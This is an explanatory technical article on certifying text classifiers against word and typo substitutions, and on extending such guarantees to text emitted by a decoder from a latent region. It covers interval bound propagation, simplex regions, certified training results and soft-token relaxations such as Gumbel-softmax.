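# Certifying text classifiers in continuous embedding space: when the guarantee covers the tokens a decoder emits

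## What is certified, and what the decoder emits

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Spam filters, search ranking and content moderation all depend on text classifiers. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) describe text classification as one of the most widely deployed applications of neural language models.

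Neural classifiers do well on average, but replacing a few words with near-synonyms can flip the label of a review even though any human reader would find the same opinion in it. Certification tries to rule this out by proof. A verifier, a program that analyses the classifier's equations, shows that the label stays correct over a whole set of inputs without testing each one. The proof is about vectors, because neural networks compute on vectors, but people want the guarantee for sentences. Much of the difficulty of certifying text comes from this mismatch, which gets worse when the sentences come from a second neural network rather than from a list of synonyms.

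### From a review to a margin

A classifier given the review "They made the best films." first cuts it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. This review has six tokens (five words and a full stop), though a vocabulary of word pieces might split "films" into "film" and "s". The classifier then uses a table to look up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) started from vectors of 300 numbers per word, which would turn this review into 1,800 numbers.

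From there on, the computation uses only numbers. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) write the network as a chain of transformations, z_k = h_k(z_{k−1}). The input z_0 is the embeddings of the whole sentence joined into one long vector, and the output after K layers is a list with one score per label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Many classifiers also turn the scores into probabilities, but this keeps their order and so doesn't change the output label.

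Suppose the review scores 2.1 for "positive" and −0.4 for "negative" (invented numbers). The margin is the difference, 2.5. In general, if s(v, i) is the score of label i for the input vector v, and y is the correct label, then

m(v) = s(v, y) − max { s(v, i) : i ≠ y }.

A positive margin means the label is correct, a negative margin means it is wrong, and a zero margin means there is a tie. Huang and colleagues accept a tie, whereas Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, require the margin to be strictly positive. The strict rule is safer because the label in a tie depends on how the software handles equal numbers.

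### What a certificate proves

Jia and colleagues give "better" as a substitute for "best", "delivered" for "made" and "movies" for "films". With two options for each of three words, the review has eight versions, and anyone can run them all through the classifier. Typos add more versions. Huang and colleagues count 2,951 variants of the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to three typos, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard, and checking them all is still feasible.

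Real reviews have too many possible versions to check one by one. The options multiply from word to word, and Jia and colleagues allow up to eight substitutes for each word. With nine options per position (the original and eight substitutes), 33 words give more than 10^31 versions. The median review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, has 10^31 versions, and the largest count is 10^271. A computer that checked a billion versions a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review. A search program often finds a version that the classifier gets wrong, but when it finds none, one may still exist.

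A certificate is a proof that a classifier has a given property on one stated set of inputs. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), which still uses fairly small recurrent and convolutional networks, requires the classifier to give the same correct label to every text that the substitution sets allow. Zhou and colleagues require, for any kind of network, that the margin be above zero for every vector x in a set C.

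The set usually contains more than the sentences. A common choice is the convex hull of the allowed embeddings, meaning all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. For "best" and "better", the hull is the straight line between two points, and the vector halfway along it may not be the embedding of any word. The hull contains infinitely many points, but its shape is simple enough for a verifier to analyze. As Huang and colleagues note, whatever holds on the larger set also holds on the smaller one inside it, so if the margin is positive along the whole line, it is positive for both words.

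The converse does not hold, because the margin may fall below zero at a midpoint that corresponds to no word, and then the verifier cannot certify the hull even though every actual sentence is safe. The share of undecided reviews can be large. Jia and colleagues tested one network, trained on extra reviews with randomly substituted words, on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Their search program failed to break it on 35.2% of the reviews, but their verifier could certify only 0.3%, leaving about 35% with neither a counterexample nor a proof. A stronger search might have found counterexamples for more of these, or the bounds may have been loose; Jia and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

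A verifier is sound if it never certifies a set that contains a counterexample. It is complete if it certifies every set on which the property holds, which the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes as having no false alarms. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) divides methods into complete ones, which translate the network into a system of constraints and solve it, and approximate ones, which push a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer. Approximate methods may return "unknown", while complete methods take more computing time. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This means no known algorithm handles every large case quickly.

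Completeness is also relative to the set. A complete verifier applied to the convex hull determines exactly whether the property holds throughout the hull, but it may still fail to certify the eight reviews even when the property holds for all of them.

A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong certificates if its code has bugs. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 counterexamples hidden in them and ran existing verifiers on them. They found bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which had certified sets that contained a known counterexample.

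*Lipschitz Thinking* points out that a certificate, as that survey defines it, establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The margin above refers to the correct label, so a positive margin establishes both stability and correctness, but only when the correct label is known. For an unlabelled review, the verifier can use the predicted label instead and prove that it does not change.

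### Text from a latent region

Word substitution leaves a sentence's structure unchanged, but people also rephrase whole sentences. A natural way to cover this is to generate the rephrasings with a second network. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained an encoder that turns a sentence into a single hidden vector z, and a decoder that turns z back into a sequence of tokens. Their training method makes each sentence occupy a soft region of the hidden space instead of a point, so vectors near the original should also decode to plausible text. Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) built a paraphrasing system on this idea in *A Deep Generative Framework for Paraphrase Generation*. Their decoder receives the original sentence as well as z, and each new z drawn from the hidden space can give another paraphrase.

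Some language models still generate a sentence from only a hidden vector and a start marker, as *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) present a system that stores a text of up to 1,024 tokens in 256 hidden vectors and reproduces up to 97.4% of test documents word for word.

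Let Z be a latent region, such as a small ball around the hidden vector of "They made the best films." The decoder produces a text from each point of Z, and the classifier takes that text as input. We want a guarantee that the classifier labels all of these texts correctly.

What the decoder does at each point is a loop, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lays out plainly. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, the decoder selects one token and appends it to the text so far, and the model computes new scores. In greedy decoding the selected token is always the one with the highest score. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, write this as an argmax, the operation that returns the position of the largest entry in a list. With z as the decoder's input, it becomes

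y_{t+1} = argmax P( · | z, y_0, …, y_t ),

and the loop ends when the winner is a special end marker. Sampling draws the token at random instead, with the model's probabilities as weights.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters for a certificate. Greedy decoding is the simpler case because it makes the text a function of z, written g(z). Plain sampling gives every token some probability, so a single z can in principle yield any text, including "They made the worst films", and no useful certificate covers every possible text. In practice, samplers often cut off the unlikely tokens, and a certificate then has to cover every text that the remaining tokens can form.

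### Why rounding is discontinuous

Rounding here is the step that turns a list of scores into one token. A slight change in z changes the scores only slightly, but it can replace the token with a different one. Suppose that at the fourth position "best" scores 3.0001 and "worst" scores 3.0000. Raising the score of "worst" by 0.0002 makes the decoder emit "worst", and the embedding that the classifier receives jumps by the full distance between the two words, however small the shift in score. If the top two scores differ by d, the token stays the same as long as every score moves by less than d/2. At a tie, d is zero, so even the smallest shift can change the token.

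Bowman and colleagues took the hidden vectors of two sentences from an ordinary autoencoder, trained without their own method, and decoded greedily from points on the line between them. One step along the line turns "i were to buy any groceries" into "horses are to buy any groceries". An earlier step drops three words at once. Their own method gives much more sensible sentences along such a line, but its output still consists of whole words, so it must switch at some point between two different texts.

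Near-ties are common enough to change a decoder's output even when nobody is looking for them. Computers make tiny errors when adding numbers, and these errors depend on the order of addition. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared greedy outputs that should have been identical. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect when a server processes a prompt alone or together with others. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), checking four tokens in one pass instead of one at a time changed the greedy output for 90 of 150 prompts within 128 tokens. At 5.6% to 10.8% of positions, depending on the benchmark, the top scores were so close that the smallest step in the 16-bit number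 format could swap their order.

Although none of these experiments moved a hidden vector on purpose, they show that arithmetic noise alone is enough to reach the switching points, so a deliberate move through a latent region will reach them too. They also show that g is a function only when the hardware, number format and batch are fixed.

The classifier also ends in an argmax, and there too Kasa and colleagues found that purely numerical changes switch labels only where the two leading classes are nearly tied. A verifier can avoid this argmax by working with the margin, which is continuous. The decoder's argmax is harder to avoid because its result goes back into the decoder, where it alters all later scores, and then into the classifier. It can even change the length of the text, if the end marker is chosen one position earlier.

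### The transfer condition

Let E(g(z)) be the sequence of embeddings that the classifier computes from the emitted text g(z), and let R be the region of embedding space on which a verifier has proved the margin positive. The guarantee for emitted text then needs two premises:

1. E(g(z)) ∈ R for every z ∈ Z.
2. m(v) > 0 for every v ∈ R.

Together the two premises give m(E(g(z))) > 0 for every z in Z, so the classifier labels every emitted text correctly. The first premise is the transfer condition. The second is an ordinary certificate that does not involve the decoder, so even a correct proof of it does not cover an emitted text g(z) if E(g(z)) falls outside R. Calling the labels correct also assumes that y is the right label for every emitted text, which is false if the decoder emits "They made the worst films".

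There are three approaches to choosing R and what to prove about it. The first includes in R the embeddings of all tokens allowed at each position and uses interval arithmetic to carry bounds on R through the classifier. The second certifies the decoder's continuous output, replacing each emitted token with a soft token, the average of all token embeddings weighted by the decoder's probabilities. The third keeps the token choice discrete, as Wang and colleagues did for an image-captioning model by writing the argmax into the verification problem with a yes-or-no variable for each token.

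## Enclosing every allowed word substitution

When the region R includes every allowed token, a successful proof is valid whatever else R contains, though the extra points can make a proof fail. The approach therefore needs no theory of what the points between words mean. The proof also holds against attacks not yet invented, as long as they use only allowed words.

When the list of substitutes is fixed, the transfer condition holds automatically because the verifier builds R to enclose the listed vectors. The hard part is proving a positive margin on all of R. Jia and colleagues trained a network to make this proof succeed, which raised the share of certified reviews from 0.3% to 74.2%.

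### From word lists to a box

For a text x with words x_1, …, x_L, Jia and colleagues write S(x, i) for the set of words allowed at position i, including the original word. An allowed text takes one word from each set, chosen independently. For example, in "They made the best films.", S(x, 4) is {best, better}.

To build these sets, Jia and colleagues looked up the eight nearest neighbours of each word, within a distance limit, in a "counter-fitted" vector space, which had been adjusted to keep antonyms far apart. The classifier uses different vectors. They then used a language model to remove substitutes that did not fit the context, keeping a word only if it lowered the log-probability of the surrounding text, six words on either side, by no more than 5. Both steps use the original text, so one substitution never allows or forbids another. The attack on which they based their lists instead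 recomputed the neighbours after each change and could replace the same word several times. This let the meaning drift and made it hard to define the full set of reachable texts, which a certificate requires.

Let φ(w) be the vector of word w. For each position i and each coordinate j, the verifier records the smallest and the largest value among the allowed words:

ℓ_ij = min { φ(w)_j : w ∈ S(x, i) },  u_ij = max { φ(w)_j : w ∈ S(x, i) }.

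The intervals [ℓ_ij, u_ij] at one position form the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the allowed vectors there. The boxes at all positions together form a single box that contains every allowed text, however many words change at once. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) still uses this construction for newer kinds of network. For a review of 200 words with 300 coordinates per word, describing the box takes 120,000 numbers, however many texts it contains.

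A simpler idea is to give all interchangeable words the same vector. Substitutions would then have no effect on the classifier, so a verifier would be unnecessary. Jia and colleagues found that this would destroy too much information. If a word shares a vector with its neighbours, and they share it with theirs, the groups grow quickly. A single group would contain 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Most of the remaining words have no neighbours. The box avoids this chain because it encloses only the direct substitutes of the word in the text.

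### Interval rules, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the box through the network. For each number the network computes on the way to its scores, IBP computes an interval that contains every value the number can take while its inputs range over their own intervals. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used IBP for image classifiers, where the box comes from letting each pixel vary a little. Their rules cover affine layers and monotone activations. Jia and colleagues added rules for products and softmax, which many text models need.

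An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant: z′ = Wz + b. Convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position of the text, are also affine. The rule is easiest to write with the centre μ = (ℓ + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − ℓ)/2 of each interval:

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end. In both cases the input moves the output away from the centre by its radius times the size of the weight. For a single affine unit over a box, the resulting interval is exact.

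A monotone activation σ, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, takes a single number and never decreases as that number grows. The interval [ℓ, u] therefore becomes [σ(ℓ), σ(u)].

An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and uses gates to control what it keeps in memory. These gates multiply pairs of varying units. The extreme values of a product lie at the ends of the two intervals, so the verifier multiplies each endpoint of one interval by each endpoint of the other and takes the smallest and largest results. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. A dot product is a sum of such products, so the verifier adds up their bounds.

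Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Networks with attention use it to decide how much each word counts. The weight of word c is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all other scores are as low as possible:

u′_c = exp(u_c) / ( exp(u_c) + Σ_{j≠c} exp(ℓ_j) ).

Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives the smallest weight. If two words each have a score between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Both limits are correct, but the two upper limits add up to 1.46, while actual weights always add up to 1. IBP loses precision mainly because its intervals leave out how the weights vary together.

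The method is sound because, under every rule, the output interval contains the true output whenever the input intervals contain the true inputs. The first box contains the vectors of every allowed text, so applying the rules layer by layer gives final intervals that contain the true scores of every allowed text. If the lower bound for the correct label is above the upper bounds for all other labels, the margin is positive on the whole box. According to Gowal and colleagues, computing these bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

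The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every result. Xie and Alanwar therefore recomputed most of their certificates with each bound moved outward by more than the possible rounding error. In one of their two rechecks, all 208,020 certificates remained valid. The certificates still apply only to the network as a mathematical function, not to the lower-precision version that someone might run in practice.

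### A two-word example

Take the text "best films", with "better" allowed for "best" and "movies" for "films". Let the vectors (invented, like the weights below) be

- best (2, 1) and better (1, 2),
- films (1, 0) and movies (0, 1).

The box for the first word is [1, 2] × [1, 2], and the box for the second is [0, 1] × [0, 1]. The corner (1, 1) of the first box is the embedding of neither word. The four intervals have centres 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and each has radius 0.5.

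Write (a_1, a_2) for the vector of the first word and (b_1, b_2) for that of the second. The network has one ReLU layer with two units:

h_1 = ReLU(2a_1 + a_2 + b_1),
h_2 = ReLU(−a_1 + a_2 + b_2 − 1).

For the first unit, the centre before the ReLU is 2·1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5 and the radius is (2 + 1 + 1)·0.5 = 2, which gives the interval [3, 7]. The ReLU leaves it unchanged. For the second unit, the centre is −1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the radius is (1 + 1 + 1)·0.5 = 1.5. This gives [−2, 1], which the ReLU maps to [0, 1].

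Now let the score for "positive" be h_1 + h_2 and the score for "negative" be 3h_2. The first score is at least 3 and the second is at most 3, so bounding them separately gives a margin of at least 0, which is not enough for a certificate. Gowal and colleagues recommend merging the last layer with the margin before inserting the bounds. The margin is (h_1 + h_2) − 3h_2 = h_1 − 2h_2, and its lower bound is 3 − 2·1 = 1, which certifies all four texts.

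With only four texts, we can check the answer directly:

| Text | h_1 | h_2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| best films | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| best movies | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| better films | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| better movies | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The true minimum is 2, but IBP proved a lower bound of only 1. h_1 reaches 3 only if a_2 = 1, and h_2 reaches 1 only if a_2 = 2, so no input does both. IBP misses this because it uses separate intervals for h_1 and h_2, which don't reflect that both depend on a_2.

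This loss can prevent certification. If the score for "negative" is 4.5h_2 instead of 3h_2, the margin becomes h_1 − 3.5h_2. The four texts then have margins 6, 5, 5 and 0.5, so the classifier labels all of them correctly. But the lower bound is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the verifier leaves the text undecided.

### Training on the worst case

In a network with thousands of units, these losses accumulate. Gowal and colleagues found that training can remove much of the problem, because many different networks fit the same data and IBP gives tight bounds for some of them. Certified training looks for such a network. Jia and colleagues minimize, over all training examples,

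(1 − κ) · (ordinary loss) + κ · (upper bound on the loss over the box).

The loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. To compute an upper bound on the loss, Gowal and colleagues give the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. Gradient methods can handle the arithmetic in the interval rules, so training adjusts the weights both to narrow the intervals and to fit the labels. One pass through the training data takes two to four times as long as in normal training.

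Starting with the full box makes training harder, so Jia and colleagues shrink each interval towards the original word by a factor ε. Over the first part of training (40 passes through the data for their convolutional network), they raise ε from 0 to 1 and κ from 0 to 0.8. Using the full box from the start lowered the certified share of 1,000 development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a simpler model that averages word vectors. Raising κ slowly did not matter, since the convolutional network reached 74.5% with κ fixed.

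Training with IBP worked well for Gowal and colleagues, although earlier researchers had concluded that intervals were too crude and had turned to bounds that require more computation. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues lowered the best verified error rate from 19.32% to 8.05% for pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They computed these error rates with an exact solver, so the final check did not depend on IBP.

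### How many reviews the box certifies

Jia and colleagues tested the averaging model, a convolutional network and an LSTM on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. For each classifier, IBP gives a lower limit on the share of reviews that are safe against all allowed substitutions, and a genetic attack gives an upper limit. The attack keeps 60 altered versions of a review and changes and recombines them over 40 rounds.

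For the convolutional network with certified training, the two limits nearly meet. It withstood the attack on 75.0% of the reviews, and IBP certified 74.2%. Only eight reviews in a thousand are left without an answer. The averaging model reached 70.5% and 68.9%, and the LSTM 64.7% and 63.0%. The LSTM does worst, possibly because its long chain of calculations gives loose bounds more steps in which to grow. A normally trained convolutional network withstood the attack on only 7.9% of the reviews, and one trained on random substitutions on 35.2%. (In the abstract of the conference version, Jia and colleagues give somewhat higher accuracies for normal training and random substitutions, 12% and 41%.)

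Robust training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The robustly trained network reached only 86% on its own training reviews, less than the normally trained network reached on reviews it had never seen. Making it deeper or wider did not help, though Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the normally trained network.

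Certified training also changed the kind of errors that remain. Attacks on the normally trained network sometimes succeeded by changing a couple of words and sometimes had to change many, including 15 in one review. Attacks on the certified network either succeeded with a couple of changed words or failed. Most of the certified network's remaining errors were on reviews where it had low confidence before the attack. It had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained network.

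The method also works for pairs of sentences. On SNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a model with attention withstood the attack on 73.7% of the test examples, and IBP certified 72.4%. This result depends on the rules for products and softmax. Once a model is trained, certificates are fast to compute. For the convolutional network on IMDB, IBP processed the 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

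Xie and Alanwar recently tested the training recipe on small versions of three newer recurrent designs. They trained each design three times on IMDB, with a schedule modelled on that of Jia and colleagues. Average accuracy on unaltered reviews was 82.1% for Mamba, a network that reads text of any length with a memory of fixed size, and 84.0% and 81.3% for the other two. IBP certified 76.1%, 75.7% and 72.4% of the reviews, respectively. These results shouldn't be ranked against those of Jia and colleagues, because the substitution lists are larger. A shorter schedule reduced Mamba's accuracy to 60.0% and its certified share to 48.0%. Normally trained versions of the same networks had about 88% accuracy, but none of their predictions could be certified.

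All of these networks are small. Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen as layers are added, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable IBP result for BERT, a much deeper pretrained language model.

### At most δ substitutions

The box allows every word to change at once, but often we want to cover fewer changes, such as up to three typos in a sentence. Huang and colleagues point out that a box fits this poorly because it would still include sentences in which every character has changed. They instead build a region from the sentences with exactly one change.

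Let x_0 be the vector of the original sentence, with all embeddings joined together. Let p_1, …, p_M be the vectors of the M sentences that differ from it by a single substitution. For at most δ substitutions, the region is the convex hull of x_0 and the points

v_m = x_0 + δ(p_m − x_0),  m = 1, …, M.

Each v_m lies in the same direction from x_0 as the changed sentence p_m, but δ times as far away. Huang and colleagues call the region a simplex, the general name for shapes such as the triangle and the tetrahedron.

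It may not be obvious that this region contains the sentences with two or three changes, since none of them appears in the construction. The proof takes a few lines. Consider a sentence x′ with k substitutions at k different positions, where k ≤ δ, and number the single changes involved from 1 to k. The difference p_j − x_0 is zero everywhere except at the position of the j-th change. The changes therefore do not overlap, and we can add them:

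x′ = x_0 + (p_1 − x_0) + … + (p_k − x_0).

By the definition of v_j, each difference p_j − x_0 equals (v_j − x_0)/δ. Inserting this and collecting the terms with x_0 gives

x′ = (1 − k/δ) x_0 + (1/δ) v_1 + … + (1/δ) v_k.

The weights sum to one, and none is negative because k is at most δ. So x′ is a weighted average of the region's corners and lies inside the region.

In the two-word example, the vector of "best films" is x_0 = (2, 1, 1, 0). For δ = 2, the change to "better" gives the corner (0, 3, 1, 0), and the change to "movies" gives (2, 1, −1, 2). Neither corner corresponds to a sentence, but the point halfway between them, (1, 2, 0, 1), is the vector of "better movies".

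The proof assumes that the substitutions are at different positions and that each token has one fixed embedding. The second assumption fails for models that compute a word's vector from the whole sentence. In these models, one substitution also changes the vectors at other positions, so the combined difference is no longer the sum of the individual differences. Huang and colleagues exclude such embeddings from the start.

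The simplex is also easy to compute with, because an affine function on a convex hull takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. The verifier runs the first layer on x_0 and each v_m and records each unit's minimum and maximum. These extremes still occur at the corners after a monotone activation. From the second layer on, the verifier uses the ordinary interval rules.

The simplex can have far fewer corners than the sentence has allowed variants. In the character experiments of Huang and colleagues, each character has at most one allowed typo. The largest test case has 206 variants with at most one typo (counting the original) and 1,436,026 with at most three, which are the numbers of ways to choose up to one or up to three of 205 characters. Its simplex has 206 corners whatever δ is; a larger δ only moves them outward.

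Moving the corners outward enlarges the region, so the simplex does not always give a better bound than the box. In the two-word example, the simplex proves a margin of 5 for one substitution, which is exact, but only 0 for two, where the box proves 1. The convex hull of a single word's substitutes is smaller than the box around them. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) reports that the hull's average area is 29.2% of the box's after projecting the vectors onto a plane.

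### Attacks compared with exhaustive checking

Because they allowed at most three typos in a short sentence, Huang and colleagues could check every variant and compare the results with what an attack finds. Jia and colleagues could not make this comparison.

They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film review sentences, 1,821 of which are for testing. The classifier was a network with one convolutional layer that reads characters. They trained it in four ways: normally, on random typos, on typos chosen by an attack (adversarial training), and with IBP on the simplex. The attack, HotFlip, searches for the most damaging character replacements. The table gives the percentage of test sentences that the network labels correctly in their original form, after HotFlip, and in every variant with up to three typos.

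| Training | Original | Under attack | Every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| IBP | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The adversarially trained network does best under HotFlip attack and loses less than one point of ordinary accuracy, so anyone who had only the first two columns would choose it. But for almost half of the test sentences, it withstands HotFlip and still fails on some typo that HotFlip does not find. Exhaustive checking found one such typo, which changes "seen" to "sern" in "you 've seen them a million times ." The network trained with IBP scores 73.1% under both HotFlip and exhaustive checking. This comparison is the best evidence for proofs over attacks, because it measures both against the complete answer. The 73.1% comes from exhaustive checking, but Huang and colleagues report that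 IBP certifies a comparable share with two runs of the network per sentence.

The advantage of IBP training depends on how much the attacker may change. When Huang and colleagues allowed up to three synonym substitutions per sentence on SST, each test sentence had at most 5,136 variants, and the attack missed much less. Adversarial training scored 74.6% under exhaustive checking and 85.0% on the original sentences, while IBP training scored 76.5% and 81.7%. Gaining about two points of robustness while losing about three points of ordinary accuracy is not obviously a good trade. On AG News, a set of news articles, with up to two typos, adversarial training scored 81.6% under exhaustive checking and 90.5% on the original texts, while IBP training scored 87.1% and 87.6%. Certified training therefore helps most when the variants are too numerous for a search to cover, but in those cases the result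 can't be checked exhaustively either.

### The list comes first

Everything so far depends on a list of allowed tokens for each position, drawn up before the verifier starts. For synonyms and typos, the list can come from a dictionary or a keyboard layout. The certificate covers only the substitutes on that list, so if it was computed for eight substitutes per word, an attacker may still succeed with a ninth. Even for synonyms, Bouri and colleagues object that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, which they call "often unrealistic in practice".

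Making the lists of allowed substitutions very long can work in principle. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM on an artificial task in which the label depends only on whether the first and last words of a sequence are the same. They let every word in between become any word in the vocabulary, and IBP still certified all 1,000 test sequences, although each had at most ten words and the words in between had no bearing on the label. Xie and Alanwar allowed extra text of any length before real reviews, as well as substitutions in the reviews themselves. When the extra text could only repeat one common word, they certified 85.5% of 200 reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for a second design. When it could use the eight most common words in any order, they certified none.

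The box and the simplex also require fixed positions because they compare texts word by word, so neither covers a text with a word inserted or deleted. Jia and colleagues name insertions and deletions as future work. They also leave open whether IBP can give useful bounds for sequence-to-sequence tasks such as machine translation, where the network produces a text instead of a label.

Both requirements are a problem for a paraphrasing decoder. Its output has no fixed length, and the tokens it can emit at the fourth position depend on the hidden vector z and the three tokens before it. A verifier can't look up these possible tokens in a dictionary, so it would have to derive them from bounds on the decoder's scores.

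## Replacing emitted tokens by weighted averages

One way to avoid deriving the possible tokens is to skip the token choice and pass the classifier soft tokens, which are probability-weighted averages of token embeddings.

### One continuous function

Let p_v be the probability of token v at some position and E(v) its embedding. The soft token at that position is

e = Σ_v p_v E(v).

In the two-word example, "best" had the vector (2, 1) and "better" the vector (1, 2). If the decoder gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the soft token is (1.7, 1.3), a point on the line between them.

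The decoder can also take the soft token as its own next input. Shen (2022), in *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation*, points out that the whole generated sentence is then a smooth function that gradient methods can handle. The jumps disappear because a small shift in z that makes "worst" overtake "best" hardly changes the soft token or the margin.

Weighted averages are attractive for certification because they join the decoder and classifier into a single network. The interval rules already cover its parts: affine layers, monotone activations, products and softmax. Because the embeddings are fixed, the average is one more affine step. A verifier could propagate the latent region Z through both networks and get a lower bound on the margin without a list of allowed tokens. One could also train both networks to make this bound positive, as Jia and colleagues did for word substitutions.

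The soft token is also often close to the real one. If greedy decoding emits w, then

e − E(w) = Σ_{v≠w} p_v (E(v) − E(w)).

The length of this difference is at most (1 − p_w)·D, where D is the largest distance from E(w) to any other embedding. When the decoder gives w a probability of 0.99, the difference is at most 1% of D. If the decoder is nearly certain at every position, the soft sequence is almost the same as the emitted one. The bound is weakest when the top tokens are nearly tied, because p_w may then be one half or less.

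### Sampling with a temperature

For given scores, the plain average is always the same vector, whereas a sampler emits different tokens on different runs. Gumbel-softmax imitates the individual draws. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, arrived at it independently. Both started from the Gumbel-max trick, an older way of drawing from a list of probabilities. (The trick has since grown many other extensions, for instance for drawing several samples at once, which Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, survey.)

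The trick is to draw a number U_v uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token v, compute g_v = −log(−log U_v), and emit the token with the highest value of log p_v + g_v. Each g_v has a Gumbel distribution.

It isn't obvious that this gives each token the right probability, but the proof is short. The sum log p_v + g_v equals −log T_v, where T_v = (−log U_v)/p_v, so the highest sum belongs to the smallest T_v. Each T_v is a random waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with rate p_v. The probability that token k has the shortest waiting time is

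∫₀^∞ p_k exp(−p_k t) · Π_{v≠k} exp(−p_v t) dt = p_k / Σ_v p_v = p_k.

The first factor is the density of k's waiting time at t, and the product is the probability that all other tokens take longer.

All the randomness is now in the noise, and the token is a fixed function of the noise and the probabilities. That function still ends in an argmax, however. As Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, note, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives training nothing to work with. Gumbel-softmax replaces the argmax by a softmax with a temperature τ > 0:

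y_v = exp((log p_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_u exp((log p_u + g_u)/τ).

The weights y_v then take the place of p_v in the soft token. Here is one sample for three tokens, with invented probabilities and noise:

| Token | p | g | log p + g | y at τ = 1 | y at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.311 | 0.429 | 0.112 |
| better | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.104 | 0.528 | 0.888 |
| worst | 0.1 | −0.3 | −2.603 | 0.043 | < 0.001 |

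The winner is "better", although "best" was twice as likely before the draw. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the gaps between the sums by ten, which moves weight to the winner, but "best" still has 11% of the weight. The embedding of "better" is (1, 2). If "worst" has the embedding (−2, 1), the soft token is (1.30, 1.53) at temperature 1 and (1.11, 1.89) at temperature 0.1.

The softmax and the division by τ preserve the order of the entries, so the largest entry of y always belongs to the token that the Gumbel-max trick would have emitted. That token follows the exact distribution p at every temperature, as Maddison and colleagues prove. Their result concerns only which entry is largest and does not show that the relaxation is exact. At any positive temperature, y gives every token in the vocabulary some weight, and the classifier receives the weighted average of their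 embeddings. The same is true of greedy decoding, which leaves out the noise. The emitted token has the largest weight, but the average is not that token's embedding.

Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the temperature τ for training. At low temperatures the samples are close to single tokens, but the gradients vary a lot from draw to draw. Raising the temperature makes the gradients vary less but moves the samples further from single tokens. The researchers usually start with a high τ and lower it to a small value above zero. In their experiments with autoencoders, τ never went below 0.5, at which the winner in the example would have only 60% of the weight.

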